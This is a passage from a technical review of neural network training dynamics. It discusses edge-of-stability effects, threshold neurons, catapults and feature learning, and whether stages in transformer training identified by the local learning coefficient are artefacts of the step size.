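The swings along $u$ also have a cost. Their average squared size is $2\alpha/\beta$, so they add $(\alpha/\beta)h_k$ to the group's loss, where $h_k$ is the curvature of $\ell_k$ along $u$. After a short rescaled time $\tau$, once the swings have reached that size, the group's net gain from staying at the edge is roughly

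$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,(Q_k\tau - h_k).$$

A group with high curvature along $u$ can therefore do worse at first and better later. Kwag and colleagues keep the $Q_k\tau$ term in their formula and treat the effect of the swings as a small remainder.

Because $\nabla S$ has a component along $u$, a group whose gradient aligns strongly with $u$ can have a large $Q_k$. Kwag and colleagues computed $Q_k$ directly for three seeds and compared it with the alignment, after adjusting for gradient size. The rank correlation was 0.81, and the same group ranked first on both measures at 77% of checkpoints, compared with 25% for random guessing.

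However, only about 5% of the squared length of $\nabla S$ lay along $u$. Alignment is a good predictor of which groups will benefit, but most of the sharpness-reducing drift is in directions other than $u$. Kwag and colleagues also describe the net movement at the edge as mainly along $u$, which doesn't fit this measurement.

### Controls for direction and gradient size

Input-outliers might benefit simply because they are unusual images. To test this, Kwag and colleagues pushed each one equally far in its own random direction, at right angles to the original direction. The median distance from the class average hardly changed (from 69.4 to 70.3), but the squared length of the group's gradient along $u$ fell by a factor of about ten, and the advantage at the edge largely disappeared.

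The images' gradients along $u$ add up when the images all move the same way, and partly cancel when they move in unrelated directions. A group that is far from the average must therefore also pull the network in a common direction.

The second control replaced squared error with cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy, the gradient of a confidently and correctly classified image shrinks almost to zero. The input-outliers stayed aligned with $u$, but their gradients became too small to matter. Only the output-outliers benefited, because their labels are wrong and the network keeps making large errors on them. This control is less clean than the first because changing the loss function changes the whole training path, not just the size of the gradients.

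Kwag and colleagues looked for the same pattern in natural images. For each of the 10,000 training examples, they measured its distance from the class average and the alignment of its gradient with $u$. The rank correlation was −0.11 during progressive sharpening and 0.39 at the edge, then turned negative later in training. A correlation of 0.39 is moderate, since distance then accounts for about 15% of the variation in the alignment ranks. It also doesn't show which images the network learns faster because of their alignment with the unstable direction.

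### Where the effect weakens

The group that gains most varies. In a convolutional network both kinds of outlier gained, and in a residual network the output-outliers gained most. When the task was to tell cats from dogs, the boundary points were the furthest from their class averages and gained most. Moving the input-outliers by ten times the difference between the class averages, instead of three times, made them gain most again.

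This shift may affect performance on new images. When the boundary points dominated, the branch at the edge was more accurate on 50 ambiguous test images after an attacker slightly altered their pixels. When the input-outliers dominated, the other branch did better. Both results come from a single seed, so they are only suggestive, but they fit other evidence that sharpness alone is a poor guide to performance on new data. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the gap between training and test error that depends on the whole spectrum of the Hessian.

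The trade-off weakened as the number of classes grew. On small ImageNet pictures with two or three classes, only the input-outliers learned faster at the edge, while the other three groups learned faster away from it. With five or ten classes, all four groups did better with the step size halved. With more classes, several directions of high curvature compete, and the run reaches the edge later, after the network has fitted the input-outliers. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so the two-class result is weak evidence about them.

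If the split came well after the sharpness had levelled off, the two branches ended up with similar losses. A late cut can still visibly change the loss curve. Andreyev and colleagues reduced the step size from 0.004 to 0.003 at step 150,000 of a mini-batch run with momentum. Cuts of this kind lowered the training loss at once and allowed batch sharpness to climb towards a higher plateau, except where the network had already effectively converged. Smaller oscillations alone would produce an immediate drop in loss, so the drop is not by itself evidence of a burst of learning.

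### Threshold neurons

For a small ReLU network, Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, found a critical step size that separates two different outcomes. Each input is a list of $d = 200$ numbers. All of them contain random noise, and one also contains a signal of $+3$ or $-3$. The network has to report the sign of the signal without knowing where it is. Its output is

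$$f(x) = a^-\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i+b) + a^+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i+b),$$

so it has only three parameters. If the bias $b$ is negative, a neuron outputs zero until its input is large enough, which filters out much of the noise. Ahn and colleagues call this a threshold neuron.

They trained the network on 300 examples with full-batch gradient descent and the logistic loss, starting from $b = 0$. Every run lasted 10 units of rescaled time. The bias barely moved at step sizes of 0.000025 and 0.00025. At 0.0025 it fell clearly, while the loss went up and down and the sum $a^-+a^+$ oscillated wildly. The change began at a step size of about 0.0006. Accuracy on new examples rose with the step size.

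A simplified model of early training explains the number. It has two variables, $b$ and $A = d(a^-+a^+)$. Let $g(b)$ be the average output of a neuron that receives only noise. Near $A = 0$, each step multiplies $A$ by

$$1-\frac{\eta d^2}{2}\,g(b)^2 .$$

At $b = 0$, $g(b)^2$ is $1/(2\pi)$. The factor is then below $-1$ when

$$\eta > \frac{8\pi}{d^2} \approx 0.00063 .$$

Below this step size, $A$ shrinks to zero and the bias $b$ ends up within order $1/d^2$ of its starting value. Above it, $A$ keeps overshooting, and every overshoot pushes $b$ further down. This reduces $g(b)$, and the oscillation can't die out until $g(b)$ is at most $2/(d\sqrt\eta)$. For $\eta = 0.0025$ this limit is 0.2, so $b$ has to fall to about −0.49 or lower. The same drop in $b$ brings the curvature below the stability threshold and makes the network filter out noise.

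Ahn and colleagues proved the transition only for the simplified model. Their experiment compares runs of a fixed length, so it doesn't rule out that small steps would eventually produce a negative bias in the full network. They also saw biases fall further at larger step sizes in a two-layer network with 2,000 hidden neurons and in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

### Catapults and feature learning

Zhu and colleagues linked catapults to what a network learns as well as to the loss. They measured which inputs a network relies on with the average gradient outer product (AGOP),

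$$G = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(x_i)\,\nabla_x f(x_i)^{\top}.$$

The gradients are taken with respect to the input $x$, not the weights, so $G$ shows which input directions change the output most. AGOP alignment is the cosine similarity between the network's $G$ and the true function's $G$, and it equals 1 when one is a positive multiple of the other.

In one task, each input had 100 random coordinates and the correct answer was the product of the first two. A two-layer network learned from 2,000 examples at half the critical step size for the full dataset.

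| Batch size | Test loss | AGOP alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (full batch) | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

Smaller batches produce more catapults, which could explain this trend. With a step size 20 times smaller, which should prevent catapults, batch size had little effect on test performance. This control doesn't fully separate the effect of catapults from that of ordinary batch noise, because the noise also shrinks with the step size. A fairer test would compare batches of 5 at the small step size with batches of 100 at the large step size, because both have the same ratio of step size to batch size.

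Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem in their full-batch runs, where they triggered catapults by raising the step size. On the same task, they raised it six times, ending at 80, and test loss fell and AGOP alignment rose as the number of catapults increased. But catapults didn't help on a task that depended equally on all the inputs. They also aren't the only way to learn the right features, since starting with weights one-tenth the usual size gave better alignment and lower test loss than several catapults did.

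Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, instead measured the alignment between the tangent kernel and the labels, which is high when the kernel's leading eigenvectors match the pattern of labels. They trained networks to roughly the same loss at several step sizes, and larger steps gave higher alignment. At the edge of stability, alignment rose when the sharpness was falling. The next table adds up the changes they report for one stretch of training in each of two networks.

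| Network | Sharpness falling | Change in alignment | Sharpness rising | Change in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 12 steps | +0.057 | 36 steps | −0.015 |
| Vision transformer | 55 steps | +0.021 | 240 steps | −0.010 |

In the vision transformer, the alignment therefore rose in jumps, one per cycle. Someone who plotted it without the sharpness could easily mistake each jump for a developmental stage. In a two-layer linear network, Jiang and colleagues found that large step sizes were much more closely linked to kernel alignment than to AGOP alignment, so Zhu and colleagues' result may not hold for every architecture.

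A step-size event can also hide learning. Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, trained small networks to imitate a known "teacher" network, using an exact version of Muon. Near the edge of stability, the loss alternated between two values for thousands of steps, and in some runs its average stayed flat or even rose. Meanwhile, the trained networks' features kept aligning with the teacher's. In the linear versions of the problem, the plateau's height is proportional to $\eta^2$, so the plateau vanishes as the step size goes to zero. In deep networks, adding momentum or using Muon's standard approximation disrupted the effect.

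### Artefact or stage?

The threshold neuron is the best case for calling a step-size event a developmental stage. The bias doesn't return to zero when the oscillation stops, and the network handles noise differently from then on. The rise in kernel alignment is also still present when runs with different step sizes have reached the same loss. In both cases the step size triggers the event, and the data help determine what the network learns from it.

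The split runs are weaker evidence on this point, because faster progress on one group of images is not a new ability and the slower branch may catch up. In a smaller experiment, Kwag and colleagues also found that a relevant change in structure came before the edge of stability. They trained 50 hidden neurons on 208 points in a plane, eight of which they had displaced together. Two neurons came to respond to most of the displaced points and to at most 1.5% of the others. One was selective from the start, and the other became selective shortly before the sharpness reached the threshold. By then the network had already fitted the displaced points. The most dramatic part of their loss curve, a fluctuation over three orders of magnitude, came afterwards.

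Even a lasting change need not come from a posterior transition. The two branches of a split run have the same data, network and loss function, and therefore the same posterior, so the posterior can't explain why they diverge. In the simplified threshold-neuron model, every point with $A = 0$ minimizes the loss, whatever the bias. Around each of these points the loss rises as the square of $A$, so the LLC is $1/2$ at all of them and, as with the catapult, there is no critical sample size.

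In the full network, by contrast, a negative bias filters out noise and should lower the expected loss, so the posterior may well shift to negative biases as the data accumulate. If so, a Bayesian transition does connect the two kinds of solution. But its critical sample size would depend on the signal, the noise and the number of inputs, not on the step size, so it couldn't explain why, with the same 300 examples, the bias falls at a step size of 0.0025 and does not fall at 0.00025.

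If an event depends on the step size, the posterior can't explain its threshold, but the event isn't necessarily an artefact. A further test is to continue both branches of a split run at the same small step size until they reach the same loss, then compare their internal structure and their answers on new data. Any remaining difference is a lasting effect of the time one branch spent at the edge.

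## Stages in transformer training found with the local learning coefficient

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC through the training of two transformers. They treat each plateau in the LLC as a boundary between developmental stages, then look for new structure that formed in the network between boundaries. If a boundary were a step-size event, they would be looking for structure to explain a change that the optimizer caused. They don't test for this directly, but their appendices contain enough detail to rule out some possibilities and reveal others.

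### Two small transformers

The first network is a two-layer language model with eight attention heads per layer and 3.4 million parameters. It learned to predict the next token in text from the Pile, a large public dataset, over 50,000 training steps with 100 sequences per batch.

The second is a transformer with 51,717 parameters that learns linear regression. Each sequence contains up to eight inputs with noisy outputs and has its own hidden rule, a list of four weights. To predict an output well, the network must infer the rule from the earlier examples in the sequence. This is a simple case of in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from its input without changing its parameters. The network trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256. Both networks trained on new data at every step.

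### From plateaus to stages

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, fitted a smooth curve to the estimates, and calculated the curve's slope against the logarithm of the step number. They placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero. If the slope approached zero and grew again without changing sign, they placed a boundary where it was closest to zero, provided it was within a chosen tolerance.

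In their stage names, LM stands for language model and LR for linear regression (not learning rate).

| Stage | Steps | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | What changed in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses position, learns common short sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
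| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts without using the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns in context |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Output weights collapse, large inputs cause errors |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The collapse spreads to earlier layers |
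| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing significant found |

At four of the eight boundaries, the sign in the LLC column changes because the LLC switches between rising and falling, so its slope must pass through zero. At the other four (LM1–LM2, LM4–LM5, LR1–LR2 and LR3–LR4), the LLC keeps moving in the same direction, so the boundary is less firm and can depend on the tolerance. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the result is also sensitive to checkpoint spacing and the amount of smoothing.

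### Evidence for the language model's stages

At the end of LM1, the model's predictions were about as close as they ever came to the frequencies of bigrams (pairs of consecutive tokens) in the training data, within 0.3 nats of the best possible score. The model had learned which token tends to follow which, but hardly used the rest of the text.

Switching off the model's information about token positions made almost no difference to its loss until LM2, when it began to raise the loss. The model also became much better at completing common sequences of three or four tokens. To separate this from general improvement, Hoogland and colleagues compared the model's loss on these sequences with its loss at the same positions in ordinary text.

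In LM3 and LM4, the model developed an induction circuit, which continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Two heads in the first layer learned to attend to the previous token. Two in the second layer learned to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, so that the model could predict what had followed it there. After the circuit formed, the model got better at completing the name "Dursley" when it had appeared earlier in a passage. Its loss late in a sequence also fell relative to its loss near the start, which is the usual sign of in-context learning.

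The boundaries don't mark exactly when changes begin. The heads of the induction circuit had started to read from one another's outputs in stage LM2, before their attention patterns changed. In a one-layer model trained for comparison, the bigram and position changes also came at step 900, which was that model's second LLC boundary rather than its first.

### Evidence for the regression stages

The average hidden rule is zero, so without the examples the best prediction is always zero. In LR1, the network's predictions shrank towards zero. In LR2, the network learned to use the examples, and its errors fell sharply.

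LR3 and LR4 are less like gaining an ability. The network kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on those with unusually large inputs. Many of the weights in its last normalization layer, which rescales the network's internal signals, went to zero, so its output depended on only a few internal dimensions. Parameters that feed the unused dimensions no longer affect the output, which could explain part of the large fall in the LLC. The regression network was trained without weight decay, so no explicit penalty on the weights caused this collapse.

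### What a step-size explanation would predict

If catapults set off by unlucky batches caused the stage boundaries, the boundaries should move when the order of the batches changes. Hoogland and colleagues trained each transformer with five random seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the batches. Stages LM1 to LM4 appeared in every language-model run, and all five regression stages appeared in every regression run with little variation. LM5 was less stable and split further in three of the five runs. Random spikes therefore explain LM1 to LM4 and the regression stages poorly.

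However, arrival at the edge of stability could still cause a boundary that recurs across seeds, because runs with the same settings could all arrive at about the same step.

A learning-rate schedule could also produce a recurring boundary. The language model used AdamW at a constant rate of 0.001, so none of its boundaries comes from a scheduled change in learning rate. The regression network used Adam with a rate that rose linearly to 0.003 at step 250,000 and then fell linearly. If the other settings stayed fixed, the stability threshold would have been lowest near the peak, but the peak falls in the middle of LR4, with no boundary nearby. This is only mild evidence against the schedule as the cause, because a network can respond to a change in learning rate with a delay.

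Hoogland and colleagues didn't vary the learning rate in the runs they divided into stages. A side experiment used a peak rate of 0.01 for regression networks trained on different numbers of hidden rules. All of them first moved towards the prediction that suits the average rule, as in LR1, so that behaviour also occurs at a peak rate about three times as high. But these networks also lacked one of the usual weight matrices, by mistake, and the experiment doesn't show when the later stages occurred.

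The missing test is a rerun of the language model at half the learning rate. Each step would then cover half as much rescaled training time, so boundaries that don't depend on the step size should move to about steps 1,800, 13,000, 17,000 and 34,000. If reaching the edge of stability caused one of them, that boundary should move further or disappear. Because the model sees new text at every step, the slower run would also have seen twice as much text by each boundary. Halving the batch size as well would correct for this but would make the steps noisier.

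The one-layer model's LLC estimate fell between steps 400 and 900, shortly before a noticeable bump in the loss. Hoogland and colleagues didn't investigate why, though they saw a similar order of events in LM3. In a catapult, the loss usually rises first.

### Curvature revealed one boundary in four

If the stages were sharpness events, the sharpness should change at their boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues measured the largest Hessian eigenvalues and the sum of all eigenvalues for the regression network, using 1,024 samples. These measures revealed only one of the network's four stage boundaries.

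The curvature and the LLC both rose in the first part of LR2. From about step 20,000, the curvature fell while the LLC kept rising. Both fell in the first part of LR3, but at about step 120,000 the curvature started to rise again while the LLC kept falling. This last change is close to the boundary between LR3 and LR4, so it is probably the one found with the Hessian.

The regression network crossed three stage boundaries without a clear change in curvature, which is evidence against a simple sharpness explanation. The comparison also shows that the LLC was not just another measure of sharpness. But it covers only the regression network, so it doesn't show whether curvature changed at the language model's boundaries.

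The Hessian measurements also don't show how close the network was to instability, because Adam's threshold applies to curvature divided by the recent size of each parameter's gradients. Adam also averages past gradients, whereas Polyak momentum adds them up. At a momentum parameter of 0.9, this reduces the weight of each gradient tenfold and raises the threshold from $3.8/\eta$ to $38/\eta$. At the language model's learning rate of 0.001, that is 38,000. (This assumes that the rescaling is constant for long enough to define a threshold.)

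A made-up network with two independent parameters shows how misleading the ordinary Hessian can be.

| Parameter | Ordinary curvature | Recent gradient size | Rescaled curvature | Below 38,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | yes |
| $w_2$ | 1 | 0.00001 | 100,000 | no |

The ordinary sharpness of 100 is the curvature along $w_1$, which is stable. The parameter $w_2$ is unstable, even though its ordinary curvature is a hundred times lower. If the recent gradients of $w_2$ had been ten times larger, its rescaled curvature would be 10,000 and both parameters would be stable, with no change in the ordinary Hessian. A network can therefore cross Adam's threshold while its ordinary sharpness stays the same.

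Between steps 20,000 and 120,000, the regression network's learning rate rose at least fourfold and its curvature fell, as expected at the edge of stability when the threshold is falling. The learning rate then roughly doubled again by step 250,000, but the curvature began to rise. Either the network was no longer at the edge or Adam's rescaling had changed enough to compensate, and the ordinary Hessian isn't enough to tell which.

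*LionVote* (2026), which adapts the learning rates of the sign-based optimizer Lion, likewise notes that such methods need a different measure of sharpness and a different threshold. Even the right threshold may be only approximate in a real network. *The Road Taken* (2026) compared several families of optimizers against thresholds that are exact for quadratic losses and found that sharpness relative to the threshold deviated systematically, with a median that rose to about 1.62 at higher learning rates. A convincing test of the transformer stages would therefore measure the rescaled curvature at each stage boundary and check whether a slightly larger step makes training unstable. This test is more pressing because Cai and colleagues found that AdamW pretraining often runs close to its stability limit.

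### LLC estimates away from a minimum

The LLC is defined at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in training usually isn't at one, especially if it is oscillating at the edge of stability. Hoogland and colleagues found that LLC estimates were stable throughout training if a strong enough penalty kept the sampler close to the checkpoint. They call explaining this theoretically an open problem, and suggest that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of some other function that does have a critical point at the checkpoint.

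The estimator's formula shows how swings could distort the result. It is

$$\hat\lambda = \kappa\,\bigl(\overline{L} - L(\theta)\bigr),$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the loss at the checkpoint, $\overline{L}$ is the average loss along the sampler's random walk, and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the settings. Suppose the checkpoint is on a steep wall, where its loss is higher than on the valley floor by $\Delta$. The walk soon slides down to the floor, so $L(\theta)$ is too high for the comparison and the estimate comes out too low by about $\kappa\Delta$. The estimated LLC would then fall when the swings grow and rise when they shrink, even if the true LLC of the valley stayed the same.

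For the language model, the general rule in the appendix gives $\kappa = 100/\log 100 \approx 21.7$, so swings that added 0.07 to the loss could produce the entire LLC decrease of 1.57 in LM3. The evidence for that stage therefore depends more on the attention heads than on the fall in the LLC.

The decrease of 44.1 in LR4 is much harder to explain this way. For the regression network, $\kappa$ is about 67 or 148, depending on which of the paper's settings is used, so the swings would have to add about 0.66 or 0.3 to the loss, respectively. The test loss fell by 0.05 over the same stage, which makes such an increase unlikely.

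LR5 is the regression stage that swings in training could most easily explain. Its learning rate fell from about 72% of the peak to nearly zero, which should have damped any remaining swings. If the loss due to the swings fell by 0.024 to 0.053, that would account for the full rise of 3.56 in the LLC, and the test loss fell by 0.029. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change inside the network during this stage. LR5 may therefore reflect only the end of the learning-rate schedule. Estimating the LLC again after averaging the weights over nearby steps would help settle this.

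### An analogy with the posterior

Hoogland and colleagues present the link between the posterior and training as an analogy. The analogy motivated their use of LLC plateaus as stage boundaries, but they write that the general connection "remains to be understood". They also do not claim that changes in the LLC cause changes in structure.

The crossing equation from the background section shows how loose the analogy is. With the table's values and no constant term, the posterior would switch at about 42 data points for LM1, 81 for LM2 and 99 for LM4. The model had already seen 90,000 sequences by the end of LM1, so these figures don't match training time, even though every batch in these runs is new. The order doesn't fit either, since LM5 would switch at about 14 data points, before all the others. These figures are very rough, because the LLC estimates depend on the sampler's settings and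 the ends of a stage needn't be minima, but they do show that the formula can't be used to date the stages.

The stages with a falling LLC are harder to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. In LM3, LR3 and LR4, both the loss and the estimated LLC fell, so the crossing equation has no solution unless the constant terms are large. Taken at face value, these stages are evidence against the hypothesis.

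Hoogland and colleagues note that existing theories of neural network development don't account for these decreases in the LLC. The free energy formula favours a lower LLC at equal loss, so a bias towards degenerate solutions might drive the collapse of the weights. But an ideal Bayesian learner wouldn't have settled in the more complex region first. Hoogland and colleagues suggest the difference may come from gradient-based training itself. Large steps are one possible cause, but without a learning-rate sweep there is no evidence for or against this.

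### Stages in reinforcement learning

The transformer work uses the LLC to divide training runs into stages, then looks for changes in structure and behaviour. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* instead defines each phase by the agent's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its moves, and then checks the LLC. A run counts as in a phase when its policy is close enough to a fixed description, such as "up or left with equal probability", so the phases can't be artefacts of the LLC estimator.

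The agent moves through an 11 by 11 grid to reach a goal. The training runs covered twelve combinations of two settings, with 14 or 15 random seeds for each. One setting was the share of episodes in which the goal could be anywhere instead of in the top-left corner. The other was the discount factor, which determines how much less a reward is worth when it comes later. The LLC estimates came from a separate set of 25 seeds at a single combination. The mean estimate was 28 in the first phase (standard deviation 6), 126 in the second (47) and 329 in the third (85).

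In the 23 runs that passed through all three phases, the change in the LLC estimate per unit of reward differed between the two transitions by more than chance would explain ($p \approx 0.0001$). This suggests that the estimate is not simply the shortfall in reward on another scale, which would change at the same rate at both transitions. The total size of the weights rose steadily throughout training rather than in steps.

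The timing of the phases depended strongly on the task. When 60% of episodes allowed the goal to be anywhere, the agent moved from the first phase to the second at about step 740 with a discount factor of 0.97 and step 990 with 0.98, according to a formula fitted to the runs. At 0.99, the agent skipped the second phase and went straight to the third. A stage can move or disappear when the task changes, even at a fixed step size, so its disappearance in a learning-rate sweep is informative only if everything else stays the same.

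All of these runs used Adam at a constant learning rate of 0.00005, so a learning-rate schedule can't have caused the jumps in the LLC. A temporary oscillation is also unlikely to have caused them, because the agent kept each new policy for a long time. But because the runs used only one learning rate, they don't show whether the transitions would occur at the same rescaled time at other learning rates.

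In every run, the LLC fell gradually during the third phase while the policy hardly changed. The study attributes this to simpler internal representations of the same policy.
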